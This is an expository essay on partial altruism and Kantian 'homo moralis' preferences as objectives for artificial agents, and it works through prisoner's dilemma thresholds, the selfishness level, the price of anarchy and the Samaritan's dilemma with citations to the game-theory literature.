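# Partial altruism and Kantian preferences as objectives for artificial agents

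## Payoffs, objectives and the two extremes

Partial altruism and Kantian preferences are objectives between pure self-interest and full concern for the common good. Economists and evolutionary biologists developed them to explain why people and animals cooperate. They can also be given to artificial agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf and interact with people or other programs that have their own interests. The designer of such an agent must decide how much those other interests should count in the agent's choices.

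An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), a research agenda on how humans and machines can improve their joint welfare, gives the example of two self-driving cars. Car A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving along rather than staying in B's lane. Both principals gain if the manoeuvre goes smoothly, but neither wants to lose time to the other. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When interests agree completely, the agents only have to coordinate. Mixed motives add problems of trust, deception and commitment.

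### Payoff and objective

A player's material payoff, written π(x, y), is what it earns from playing x against an opponent who plays y. Its objective is the function it maximises. The two are the same for a selfish agent but can differ for other agents. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, base their theory of evolving preferences on this distinction. In their model, utility drives behaviour and payoff determines which types multiply, with no mathematical relation imposed between the two. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors*, makes the same distinction for moral maxims. He takes each person's private payoffs as fixed independently of any ethics, and interprets a maxim such as "love thy neighbour" as an instruction for forming a utility function from those payoffs.

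A designer can therefore give an agent any objective, but she cannot choose the payoff, which depends on prices, traffic rules, physical damage and the other player's move. If a delivery firm's vehicle gives way at every junction, the firm still loses time, however high a value the vehicle's objective assigns to giving way.

She could also skip objectives and program fixed actions. Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, observes that if the natural environment never changed, nobody could tell a hard-wired action from a preference that leads to the same action. Once the environment changes, only individuals who can choose will adapt. The same argument applies to a designer who cannot list in advance the games her agent will play.

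A principal can sometimes get a higher payoff by giving its agent an objective other than that payoff. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that one can benefit from a commitment to act against one's own interest. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with ultimatum bargaining, where one side proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who knows that the responder dislikes unequal splits may offer more. The responder then does better than it would with a selfish objective, though this advantage depends on what the proposer knows or believes.

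### The running prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. If both cooperate, each principal earns the reward, R = 5. If both defect, each earns the punishment, P = 3. If only one defects, its principal earns the temptation, T = 7, and the other principal gets the sucker's payoff, S = 2. Any such game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Alger and Weibull use these four numbers to plot how cooperation rises as an agent becomes more moral in their sense.

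| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent defects** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent's own principal. Defecting earns 7 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so a selfish agent defects whatever it expects the other agent to do.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would drop from 3 to 2. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium between selfish agents, since an agent that switched to defection by itself would rise from 5 to 7. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both principals would prefer mutual cooperation.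 The other three outcomes are all Pareto efficient, including the two in which one principal gets 7 and the other 2, so an efficient outcome can still be unequal.

The usual remedy is to repeat the game. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and defects from then on. In the running dilemma, defecting against it gains 2 once (7 instead of 5) and loses 2 in every later round (3 instead of 5). The threat deters a selfish agent provided that each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. Conitzer and Oesterheld do not regard repetition as a full solution, because some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repeated games also have a great many equilibria, with no rule for choosing among them, and a small change in conditions can make cooperation collapse abruptly. Giving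 agents a different objective can produce cooperation even in a game played once.

### What goes wrong at each extreme

Two selfish agents in the running dilemma earn 3 each when they could have earned 5 each. Each has maximised what its designer specified, so neither has malfunctioned.

Conitzer and Oesterheld show that the loss can be much larger, even when agents are only slightly self-interested. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. Humanity cares only about the quality of the service, which is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's objective is that minimum plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, which the agents split if they tie. If both choose 7, each agent's objective is 9. An agent that drops to 6 raises its own objective to 6 + 4 = 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other, and the same is true at every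 level above 0. The only equilibrium has both at 0, where each agent's objective is 2 and the service is worthless. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but adding more quality levels makes the divergence from humanity's objective as small as one likes relative to the scale.

The other extreme is an agent that maximises total welfare, π(x, y) + π(y, x). It always cooperates in the running dilemma, because cooperating raises the total from 9 to 10 against a cooperator and from 6 to 9 against a defector. Two such agents earn 5 each, as their designers hoped. Against a selfish agent, its principal gets 2 and the other side gets 7. Both would have got 3 if it had defected, so cooperating leaves its principal 1 worse off and the other side 4 better off.

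That loss is small only because the payoffs are small. Keep R = 5 and P = 3, but let the sucker's payoff be 3 − c and the temptation 4 + c, for any c above 1. The total when one side cooperates alone is always 7, more than the 6 from mutual defection, so the welfare-maximising agent still cooperates with a defector, and its principal loses c. At c = 1,000 the principal ends with −997 while the defector's principal gets 1,004. The objective sets no limit on the principal's loss, as long as the other side gains slightly more.

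The problem can also arise without a selfish opponent. Bergstrom considers prisoner's dilemmas in which T + S exceeds 2R, as it would here if the temptation rose from 7 to 9. A welfare maximiser's best reply to either move is then the opposite move, so when two of them play, one cooperates and the other defects in equilibrium. The total payoff is 11, compared with 10 under mutual cooperation, but one principal gets 9 and the other gets 2.

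One could go further and build an agent that cares only about the other side's payoff. In Bergstrom's example, two friends each consider spending $80 on a bottle of scotch that the other values at $60. If each cares only about the friend's payoff, both buy, and each ends up $20 worse off than if neither had. Agents that maximise total welfare would keep their money. Total welfare is the sensible altruistic end of the range, because agents more altruistic than that can make everyone worse off.

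### Three proposals in between

An agent can avoid both extremes by caring somewhat about others' payoffs. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) saw an indefinite number of "impure" methods that people could follow between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". He imagined two bargainers, each of whom maximises his own utility plus a fraction of the other's, and called the fraction a coefficient of effective sympathy. As this coefficient grows, the range of settlements they might reach narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Later writers call this weight the degree of altruism, α. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton arrived at a similar rule for relatives, with the weight equal to their degree of kinship, which is one half for full siblings.

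Another proposal has the agent ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which says to act only on a maxim you could will to be a universal law. Laffont's *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics: An Introduction to Kantian Economics* (1975) brought it into economics. Bergstrom's *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings* (1995) gave it a partial form, in which you do what would be best for you if your sibling would imitate you with probability one half. Alger and Weibull (2013) allowed any weight between 0 and 1 on the universal question and named the resulting agent *homo moralis*. It is selfish at weight 0, while at weight 1 it considers only the universal question, so in the running dilemma it compares 5 with 3 and cooperates. An agent with weight 1 is no safer against a defector than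 a welfare maximiser is, so the intermediate weights are again the interesting cases.

John Roemer keeps the agent's preferences the same but changes the test for a good move, an approach he introduced in 2010 and developed in several later works. In a Nash equilibrium, each player asks whether it would gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) has each player ask instead whether it would gain if everyone changed in the same way. Mutual defection in the running dilemma fails this test because a joint switch raises each payoff from 3 to 5, while mutual cooperation passes. Roemer finds that in simple economic models with spillovers, such as the crowding of a commonly owned resource, Kantian equilibria are more efficient than the usual selfish ones. In a survey of the approach, he argues that cooperation does not require altruism.

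*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) traces the mathematical definition of Kantian equilibrium to two lines of thought besides Roemer's. One is superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same answer. The other is team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" should do. Hofstadter's idea applies unusually literally to software, since an agent may well face a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that even then philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. If it cooperates, its copy very probably cooperates too, but its choice does not cause the copy's choice, and under some theories of rational decision only causal effects should matter.

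### What "principled" could mean

A designer who finds both extremes unacceptable must choose a form for the objective and a weight. (Some researchers doubt that she should alter the agent's objective at all.) She may pick what looks reasonable, but a principled choice would need a better reason: it follows from a theorem, agents with that objective would survive selection, the people affected would accept it, or it has good results.

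The weight of one half in Bergstrom's rule for siblings is derived from the laws of inheritance rather than chosen: a sibling of someone who carries a rare gene has a one-half chance of carrying it too. Alger and Weibull derive a more general result, in which the weight equals the index of assortativity. This index measures how much more likely a rare type is than the common type to meet the rare type, in the limit as it becomes rare. Both results depend on their premises, and software does not inherit its code from two parents. Anyone who applies these weights to artificial agents has to show that something plays the role of kinship among them.

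A type is evolutionarily stable if, once common in a population, it earns more than any rare newcomer that behaves differently. For software, selection might consist of firms copying the agents that earn well and dropping the rest. Designers then have good reason to care about stability, because an unstable objective would disappear, however admirable it was. But a stable objective may be a poor one. In Alger and Weibull's theory, selfishness is stable in the running dilemma when agents meet entirely at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, and agents in a selfish population earn 3 each.

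Acceptability concerns the agent's own principal and everyone else its actions affect. Edgeworth argues for total welfare on grounds of acceptability. When two parties negotiate a contract without competitors to fix the terms, many settlements are possible, and the parties rank them in opposite orders. Neither can count on getting its way, so each may prefer the certainty of the settlement with the greatest total utility to a gamble over the whole range. The argument works only for parties who think their chances are roughly even, because a party that expects to bargain successfully has no such reason to agree.

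If we judge objectives by the payoffs they produce, which one is better depends on the game. With the temptation at 9, two welfare maximisers earn 11 between them, while two Kantian agents, which each pick the move they would want both to make, earn 10. If the temptation returns to 7 and the sucker's payoff falls from 2 to −2, the ranking can reverse. Cooperating alone now reduces the total from 6 to 5, so two welfare maximisers who both expect defection will defect and earn 3 each, whereas two Kantian agents still cooperate and earn 5 each. Bergstrom made this comparison between societies with different moral rules, but it also applies to the design of artificial agents. A designer who wants the greatest total payoff may do better with agents that aim at something else. Edgeworth had already remarked that a pure utilitarian might think it most beneficent to suppress his benevolence towards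 competitors.

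## Weighted altruism: the formula and the weight a game requires

Edgeworth's fraction translates into an objective that a designer can program directly:

u = own payoff + α × other's payoff

The agent is selfish at α = 0 and maximises total welfare at α = 1. A negative α makes it spiteful, because it gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. Weights above 1 are possible, but Bergstrom's example of two friends with bottles of scotch shows how such agents can make everyone worse off, so the useful range runs from 0 to 1. Within that range, the agent makes a sacrifice whenever its own principal loses at most α times what the other gains.

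### Converting between notations

Researchers write this objective in several ways, and their weights are not interchangeable. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) uses a weighted average, (1 − α) × own payoff + α × total welfare. Total welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so that payoff has a combined weight of (1 − α) + α = 1, while the other player's payoff has weight α. This α is the same as the one above.

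*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple a of total welfare to the agent's own payoff. The agent's own payoff then has weight 1 + a, and the other player's payoff has weight a. Dividing the objective by the positive number 1 + a doesn't change the agent's choices, so this agent behaves exactly like one with α = a/(1 + a). As α approaches 1, a grows without limit.

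Psychologists who study social value orientation, meaning how people trade their own payoff against someone else's, express it as an angle θ. The person maximises cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff, so α = tan θ. A selfish person is at 0° and someone who weighs both payoffs equally is at 45°. The table adds two forms that Apt and Schäfer discuss, and converts two weights that matter in the running dilemma.

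| Objective, for two players | Conversion | α = 1/4 | α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − α) × own + α × total | same α | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| own + a × total | a = α/(1 − α) | 0.33 | 2 |
| (1 − ξ) × own + ξ × other | ξ = α/(1 + α) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| (1 − β) × own + β × average | β = 2α/(1 + α) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| cos θ × own + sin θ × other | θ = arctan α | 14° | 34° |

Group size is another source of confusion. If an agent puts weight α on each of the others, its total concern for them grows with their number. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead divide a weight λ by the number of other agents, so an agent with λ = 1 values the others' average payoff as much as its own. In a group of seven, λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/6, and an agent that maximises total welfare has λ = 6.

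### The running dilemma at every weight

Against a cooperator, an agent's objective is 5 + 5α if it cooperates and 7 + 2α if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good when α ≥ 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 2 + 7α and defecting gives 3 + 3α, so cooperating is at least as good when α ≥ 1/4. Each threshold is the loss to the agent's principal from cooperating, divided by the gain to the other principal. The loss is 2 and the gain is 3 against a cooperator, and they are 1 and 4 against a defector.

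Two agents with the same weight below 1/4 both defect, and two with the same weight above 2/3 both cooperate. In between, each prefers the opposite of whatever the other does. The game then has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, and a mixed equilibrium, in which both randomise. To find the mixed one, let q be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Switching from defection to cooperation changes the agent's objective by 3α − 2 if the other cooperates and by 4α − 1 if it defects. The agent is willing to randomise only if these effects cancel on average:

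q(3α − 2) + (1 − q)(4α − 1) = 0, so q = (4α − 1)/(1 + α)

This probability rises from 0 at α = 1/4 to 1 at α = 2/3. At α = 1/2, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3, and each principal's average payoff is about 4.56. In the lopsided equilibria, the principals get 7 and 2, an average of 4.5. The mixed equilibrium is more plausible for two copies of the same program, because they have no way to settle which should cooperate and which should defect.

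Because of the order of the two thresholds, any weight that makes two such agents cooperate with each other also makes each of them cooperate with a selfish opponent, which will exploit it. The thresholds fall in this order because an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator (7 − 5 = 2) than against a defector (3 − 2 = 1). If it gained more by defecting against a defector, the thresholds would swap. An agent with a weight between them would then cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria.

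### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer generalise the threshold for mutual cooperation to other games. A social optimum is an outcome with the greatest total payoff, and the selfishness level of a game is the smallest a at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium without randomising. They prove that this level equals the largest ratio of a deviator's gain to the resulting loss in total payoff, among all deviations from the optimum that benefit the deviator. If there are several optima, the selfishness level is the smallest of their ratios. In the running dilemma, the optimum is mutual cooperation. Defecting from it gains the defector 2 and lowers the total from 10 to 9, so the selfishness level is 2, which again means α = 2/3.

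The required weight does not depend on the punishment payoff, so it is the same whether two agents that fail to cooperate lose almost everything or almost nothing. Apt and Schäfer show that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any ratio above 1 between the optimal total payoff and the total payoff in the best selfish equilibrium.

The required weight varies widely from game to game, and a larger group can raise or lower it. In a prisoner's dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs c and gives each of the others b, Apt and Schäfer's result translates to α = c/(b(n − 1)). This weight falls as n grows because the same sacrifice helps more people. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, which an authority multiplies by m and divides equally among them. The required weight is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). If m = 2, it is 1/3 for four players and 4/9 for ten, and it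 approaches 1/2 in very large groups. It rises because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it put in.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, so that no α below 1 is enough. One is Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Near the output that maximises joint profit, a firm that produces slightly more gains in proportion to the increase, while the loss in joint profit grows only with its square, so the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase shrinks. The shortfall in joint profit can still be small. If two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output, selfish firms earn 89 per cent of the greatest joint profit, and firms with α = 1/2 earn 98 per cent. "Total welfare" here counts the firms' profits but not the welfare of their customers, so the firms increase it by keeping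 prices high.

A designer who knows the game can calculate the weight it requires. If she cannot foresee which games the agent will meet, only α = 1 makes a social optimum an equilibrium in all of them, but an agent with that weight accepts unlimited losses to its principal.

### Comparing payoffs between players

All these thresholds apply only if a unit of payoff means the same for both players. Suppose the second principal starts reporting its payoffs in a currency worth a tenth as much, so that 7 becomes 70 and 2 becomes 20. If the first principal's agent multiplies the reported figures by α, it now behaves as if its weight were 10α. With α = 0.1, it would always have defected on the original figures, but now it always cooperates. The second principal's agent also has weight 0.1, but it adds a tenth of the first principal's unchanged payoffs to its own principal's inflated ones, so it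 behaves as if its weight were 0.01 and defects. The first principal gets 2 and the second gets 7 in the original units, although the real stakes have not changed. A principal that can choose how to report its payoffs therefore has a reason to exaggerate them.

Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the selfishness level. The result does not cover changing the units of only one player's payoffs.

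Economic theory does not supply a common unit for different people's utilities. A person's choices between gambles determine her utility function except for its zero and its unit, so they cannot show how many of her units equal one of somebody else's. Money is a common unit, but a euro may matter more to a poor principal than to a rich one. A designer could instead rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, but this would treat a player with a trivial stake like one who might lose everything. Each convention affects how much each player's gains count, so choosing the unit is part of choosing α.

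Estimating the weight from behaviour poses the same difficulty. A generous act may reflect strong altruism or just the agent's own unusual interests. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that an observer can often separate the two by watching the same agents in different groups. Their theoretical analysis assumes that all agents share a known parameter for how randomly they choose, which in effect provides the common unit.

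### Using logarithms of payoffs

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, propose an objective that does not depend on units, and also train learning agents on it. Their main concern is fairness. They object that maximising total welfare can demand an extreme sacrifice from one person, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Their agents apply the altruistic weight to logarithms:

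u = log(own payoff) + α × log(other's payoff)

Multiplying the other's payoffs by ten now adds the same constant, α × log 10, to the objective whatever the agents do, so it doesn't affect any decision. At α = 1 the agent maximises the product of the two payoffs. Engineers first used this criterion, called proportional fairness, to divide capacity in telecommunication networks. An outcome is proportionally fair if moving to any other outcome would change the players' payoffs by percentages that add up to zero or less. In the running dilemma, moving from mutual cooperation to a lopsided outcome raises one payoff by 40 per cent and cuts the other by 60 per cent, so mutual cooperation passes this comparison.

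For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, an agent that expects cooperation must not gain by defecting:

(1 + α) log R ≥ log T + α log S, so α ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

With the running payoffs, this is log 1.4 / log 2.5, or about 0.37. This weight isn't directly comparable with 2/3, because it applies to percentage changes and the 2/3 applies to absolute ones. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the logarithmic agent needs less altruism.

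Xu and colleagues test only whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The same calculation against a defector gives a threshold of log(P/S)/log(T/P), about 0.48. This is now higher than the threshold against a cooperator, whereas with linear weights it was lower. Defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 40 per cent against a cooperator and by 50 per cent against a defector. A logarithmic agent with α = 0.4 cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects if it expects defection, which no linear weight achieves in this game. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at that weight, so two such agents can still end up with 3 each.

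Logarithms also limit how much an agent will sacrifice. When the sucker's payoff is 3 − c and the temptation is 4 + c, a welfare maximiser accepts any loss c. A logarithmic agent with α = 1 cooperates with a defector only if (3 − c)(4 + c) is at least 9, so it accepts a loss of up to about 1.3.

These advantages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every payoff in the running dilemma makes both thresholds 0.42 and eliminates the range in which the agent responds in kind. Adding 10 makes them 0.56 against a cooperator and 0.30 against a defector, the same awkward order as under linear altruism. As the added constant grows, the thresholds approach the linear values of 2/3 and 1/4. Lowering all payoffs until the sucker's payoff is nearly 0 makes the threshold for mutual cooperation nearly 0, because a drop from a positive payoff to almost nothing is a very large loss on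 a logarithmic scale.

Xu and colleagues do not use a consistent zero for payoffs. Their general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff before taking the logarithm. In the running dilemma, that would set the sucker's payoff to 0, where the logarithm is undefined. Their theorem instead uses the raw payoffs and assumes that all of them are positive. For data rates, zero has a clear meaning, since a user at rate 0 has no connection. A delivery firm could set zero at no profit on this trip, no profit this year or bankruptcy, and its vehicle would behave differently in each case. The designer no longer has to compare units between players, but she must decide which outcome counts as zero for each of them.

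### When more altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

When two equally altruistic agents play the running dilemma, a higher linear weight never lowers the total payoff. In other games, it can. Computer scientists measure the inefficiency of equilibria by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. With payoffs instead of costs, it is the greatest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is optimal. Chen and colleagues studied how the price of anarchy changes with α in several classes of games.

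In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each road rises with the number of users. In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally. In a utility game, total welfare depends on which resources at least one player has chosen, with diminishing returns. Load balancing is a congestion game in which each player picks a single machine from the same list. The table gives the worst case in each class when all players have the same α and delays grow linearly.

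| Class of games | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Load balancing, no randomising | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Caragiannis and colleagues derived the formulas for congestion and load balancing. Chen and colleagues later extended the congestion result to broader kinds of equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, and added the results for cost sharing and utility games.

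A cost-sharing example shows how altruism can do harm. Ten agents with α = 1/2 share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, although an equally good facility costs only 1. An agent that switched alone would save 1, but the other nine would together pay 20 instead of 18. Weighted by 1/2, their extra cost of 2 exactly offsets the agent's saving, so no agent has a reason to leave, and the group pays twenty times what it needs to. Selfish agents would leave because each would consider only its own saving. With α = 1, the group could be stuck at a facility of any price, since the first agent to leave always raises the group's total cost by the price of the cheap facility.

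Altruists can get stuck in the same way in congestion games. Chen and colleagues give an example in which three drivers, at α = 1, each have a delay of 9, although all three could have a delay of 3. A driver who switched routes alone would cut their own delay to 8 but add 1 to the combined delay of the others. The total would not change, so a welfare maximiser has no reason to switch, but a selfish driver would.

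In utility games, altruism may be useless. Suppose two sites need covering. The first agent can cover either site, while the second can only cover site 1 or stay idle. Currently, the first covers site 1 and the second is idle. They could cover both sites if the first moved to site 2 and the second took over site 1. But if only the first moves, they still cover just one site, and if only the second moves, both cover site 1. Neither move alone raises total welfare, so even two agents that care only about total welfare may stay where they are.

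Altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse when an improvement requires several agents to move together and the first to move harms the rest, because altruists have an extra reason not to move first. Load balancing lacks this obstacle, since an agent who leaves a crowded machine for an idle one lowers the total cost even if no one else moves. With α = 1, any inefficient allocation leaves at least one agent with such a move. However, altruism does not remove the equilibria in which agents randomise. If ten agents each pick one of ten identical machines at random, the expected total cost is 19 instead of 10, and this remains an equilibrium at every α from 0 to 1.

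The best equilibrium improves with altruism in congestion and cost-sharing games. Chen and colleagues prove that its cost in a congestion game is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, so the bound falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. A designer who can also steer her agents towards a good equilibrium, for example by letting them communicate, therefore has more reason to make them altruistic. The figures in the table are worst cases over classes of games, and the equilibria of a particular game may be much better.

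Games are harder to analyse when players have different weights. If some players in a congestion game are fully altruistic and others fully selfish, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of 7, compared with 2.5 for an entirely selfish population, though they do not show that any game reaches it. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik find that such games with general delay functions often have no equilibrium without randomising, and that it is computationally hard to determine whether one exists.

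### Altruists who cannot threaten

Repeated games can reverse the effect of altruism for a different reason. For grim trigger to deter betrayal between two agents with weight α in the running dilemma, each round must count for at least (2 − 3α)/(4 − α) times as much as the one before. This fraction falls from 1/2 for selfish agents to 1/3 at α = 1/4. A little altruism makes the threat more effective because it makes betrayal less attractive and permanent defection a greater loss.

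When α is above 1/4, the threat to punish betrayal is no longer credible. At α = 1/2, an agent facing permanent defection gets 5.5 on its own objective if it keeps cooperating and 4.5 if it carries out the punishment, and the other agent can foresee this. The agents are still tempted to betray each other until α reaches 2/3, so they need another deterrent. They can agree to switch, after a betrayal, to the lopsided equilibrium in which the betrayer cooperates and the victim defects. This is harder to arrange because both agents must expect the same asymmetric pattern.

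Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticised the view that altruism improves how families allocate resources. They argued that others can exploit altruists, who also have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. An altruist who anticipates exploitation may try to discourage it in ways that can leave everyone worse off, for instance by using up resources early so that nobody can ask for them.

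The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in a 1975 essay and called it the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose a selfish agent B can give up 1 to maintain its equipment. If it does not, the equipment breaks down and B loses 6, unless agent A gives up 2 to prevent the whole loss. A helps if 6α ≥ 2, which means its weight α must be at least 1/3. B knows this and skips the maintenance, so A gives up 2 to prevent a problem that B could have avoided by giving up 1. If α were below 1/3, B would have done the maintenance. The outcome with help is worse even by A's own altruistic objective, which is −2 instead of the −α it would have been with maintenance.

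In this example, altruism is A's only reason to help. Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, point out that Buchanan made no assumption about why Samaritans help. When they add altruism to his original model, it does not explain the dilemma by itself. They also need a parameter for how much the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who does not reciprocate.

Whether the selfish side can take advantage depends on the order of moves. The rotten kid theorem describes the favourable case, in which a selfish child behaves well because a parent who moves last will share out whatever the family has. For example, a logarithmic altruist with α = 1 that is richer than its selfish partner and can give it money will equalise their wealth. The partner then gains half of any increase in the total, so it has an incentive to make the total large. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra,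 2006) shows that an altruist who moves last gets her preferred outcome only if the selfish agent cannot manipulate how much she must give up to make him better off. B does manipulate this by skipping maintenance, which creates a situation in which A can give it 6 by giving up only 2.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dijkstra adds that when an altruist who moves last does not get her preferred outcome, the result is not Pareto efficient either. The example fits this claim if A can pay B. If A paid B 1.5 to do the maintenance, A would lose 1.5 instead of 2, and B would gain 0.5 instead of nothing.

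An altruist who moves first gets her preferred outcome if the selfish agent's action affects, at the margin, only his own payoff. If A could commit in advance never to help, B's neglect would harm only B, and B would do the maintenance. The altruistic objective does not provide this commitment, because A prefers to help once the equipment has broken down. The designer would have to add the commitment as a separate rule and make sure B knew about it.

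## Homo moralis: own payoff weighed against the payoff if everyone did the same

An altruist adds a share of the other side's payoff to its own. *Homo moralis* never looks at the other side's payoff. It maximises

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where x is its own strategy, y is the other player's, and κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what its principal actually earns. The second is what its principal would earn if the other player also used x. If the agent defects against a cooperator in the running dilemma, for example, its principal earns 7 but would earn only 3 if the other agent did the same. At κ = 1/2 the agent values this choice at 5.

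Alger and Weibull call the selfish agent (κ = 0) *homo oeconomicus* and the agent that maximises only π(x, x) (κ = 1) *homo kantiensis*.

With more than two players, the agent could imagine that all the others copy its strategy or that only some do. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which each of the others switches to the agent's strategy with probability κ, independently of the rest. With two other players and κ = 1/2, the agent gives weight 1/4 to both copying it, 1/2 to exactly one copying it, and 1/4 to neither copying it.

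### A hypothetical, not a forecast

The formula looks like the expected payoff of an agent that thinks its opponent will copy it with probability κ. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that the moral term has a similar mathematical effect to this false belief, which psychologists call magical thinking, but *homo moralis* need not hold it. In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) works out what can be inferred from the choices of agents that reason this way. He distinguishes them from magical thinkers because they don't believe they affect the opponent's choice.

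A side bet on whether the other car will give way would distinguish *Homo moralis* from a magical thinker. A magical thinker that had decided to give way would accept worse odds on the other car doing the same, because it would see its own decision as a cause of the other's. *Homo moralis* would want the same odds whatever it had decided. A designer can therefore give the agent an accurate model of its opponents and put the morality entirely in the objective.

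### The running dilemma at every degree of morality

Let x and y be the probabilities with which the agent and its opponent cooperate. The running payoffs then give

π(x, y) = 3 − x + 4y − xy and π(x, x) = 3 + 3x − x²

A small increase in x changes the first expression by −(1 + y) per unit and the second by 3 − 2x. The agent weighs these by 1 − κ and κ, so it is content with its x when

−(1 − κ)(1 + y) + κ(3 − 2x) = 0

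If two such agents behave alike, then y = x and the solution is x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). The agents never cooperate when κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate when κ is at least 2/3. Between these values, the probability of cooperation rises steadily with κ. Alger and Weibull plot this curve. The mixed equilibrium between altruists has the same formula, with α instead of κ.

The resemblance is incomplete because the altruists also have lopsided equilibria. At κ = 1/2, the condition above becomes x = 1 − y/2. An agent cooperates half the time if it is sure the other will cooperate, and always if it is sure the other will defect. The condition holds for both agents only when each cooperates with probability 2/3, which earns each principal about 4.56.

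Alger and Weibull look only for equilibria in which both agents behave alike, but others exist at low degrees of morality. When κ is between 1/4 and 1/3, one agent can defect for certain while the other cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(2κ).

| Weight (α or κ) | Two altruists | Two *homo moralis* agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | Both randomise, or one cooperates and one defects | Both randomise, or one defects and one sometimes cooperates |
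| 1/3 to 2/3 | Both randomise, or one cooperates and one defects | Both randomise |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

These results assume that the agent can choose any probability of cooperating. If it can only cooperate or defect, the thresholds change. Against a cooperator, its utility is 5 from cooperating and 7 − 4κ from defecting, so it cooperates when κ is at least 1/2. Against a defector, its utility is 2 + 3κ from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it cooperates when κ is at least 1/3.

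In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) give (T − R)/(T − P) as the degree of morality, κ, at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. This threshold is 1/2 in the running dilemma, but the formula only tests whether an agent would switch to defecting with certainty. At κ = 0.6 and against a cooperator, an agent values cooperating with certainty at 5 and defecting with certainty at 4.6, but it values cooperating with probability 5/6 at about 5.02. If agents can randomise, κ has to reach both this threshold and the altruist's threshold, (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. Mutual cooperation therefore never takes less morality than altruism in such games, although by Alger and Weibull's formula it sometimes would.

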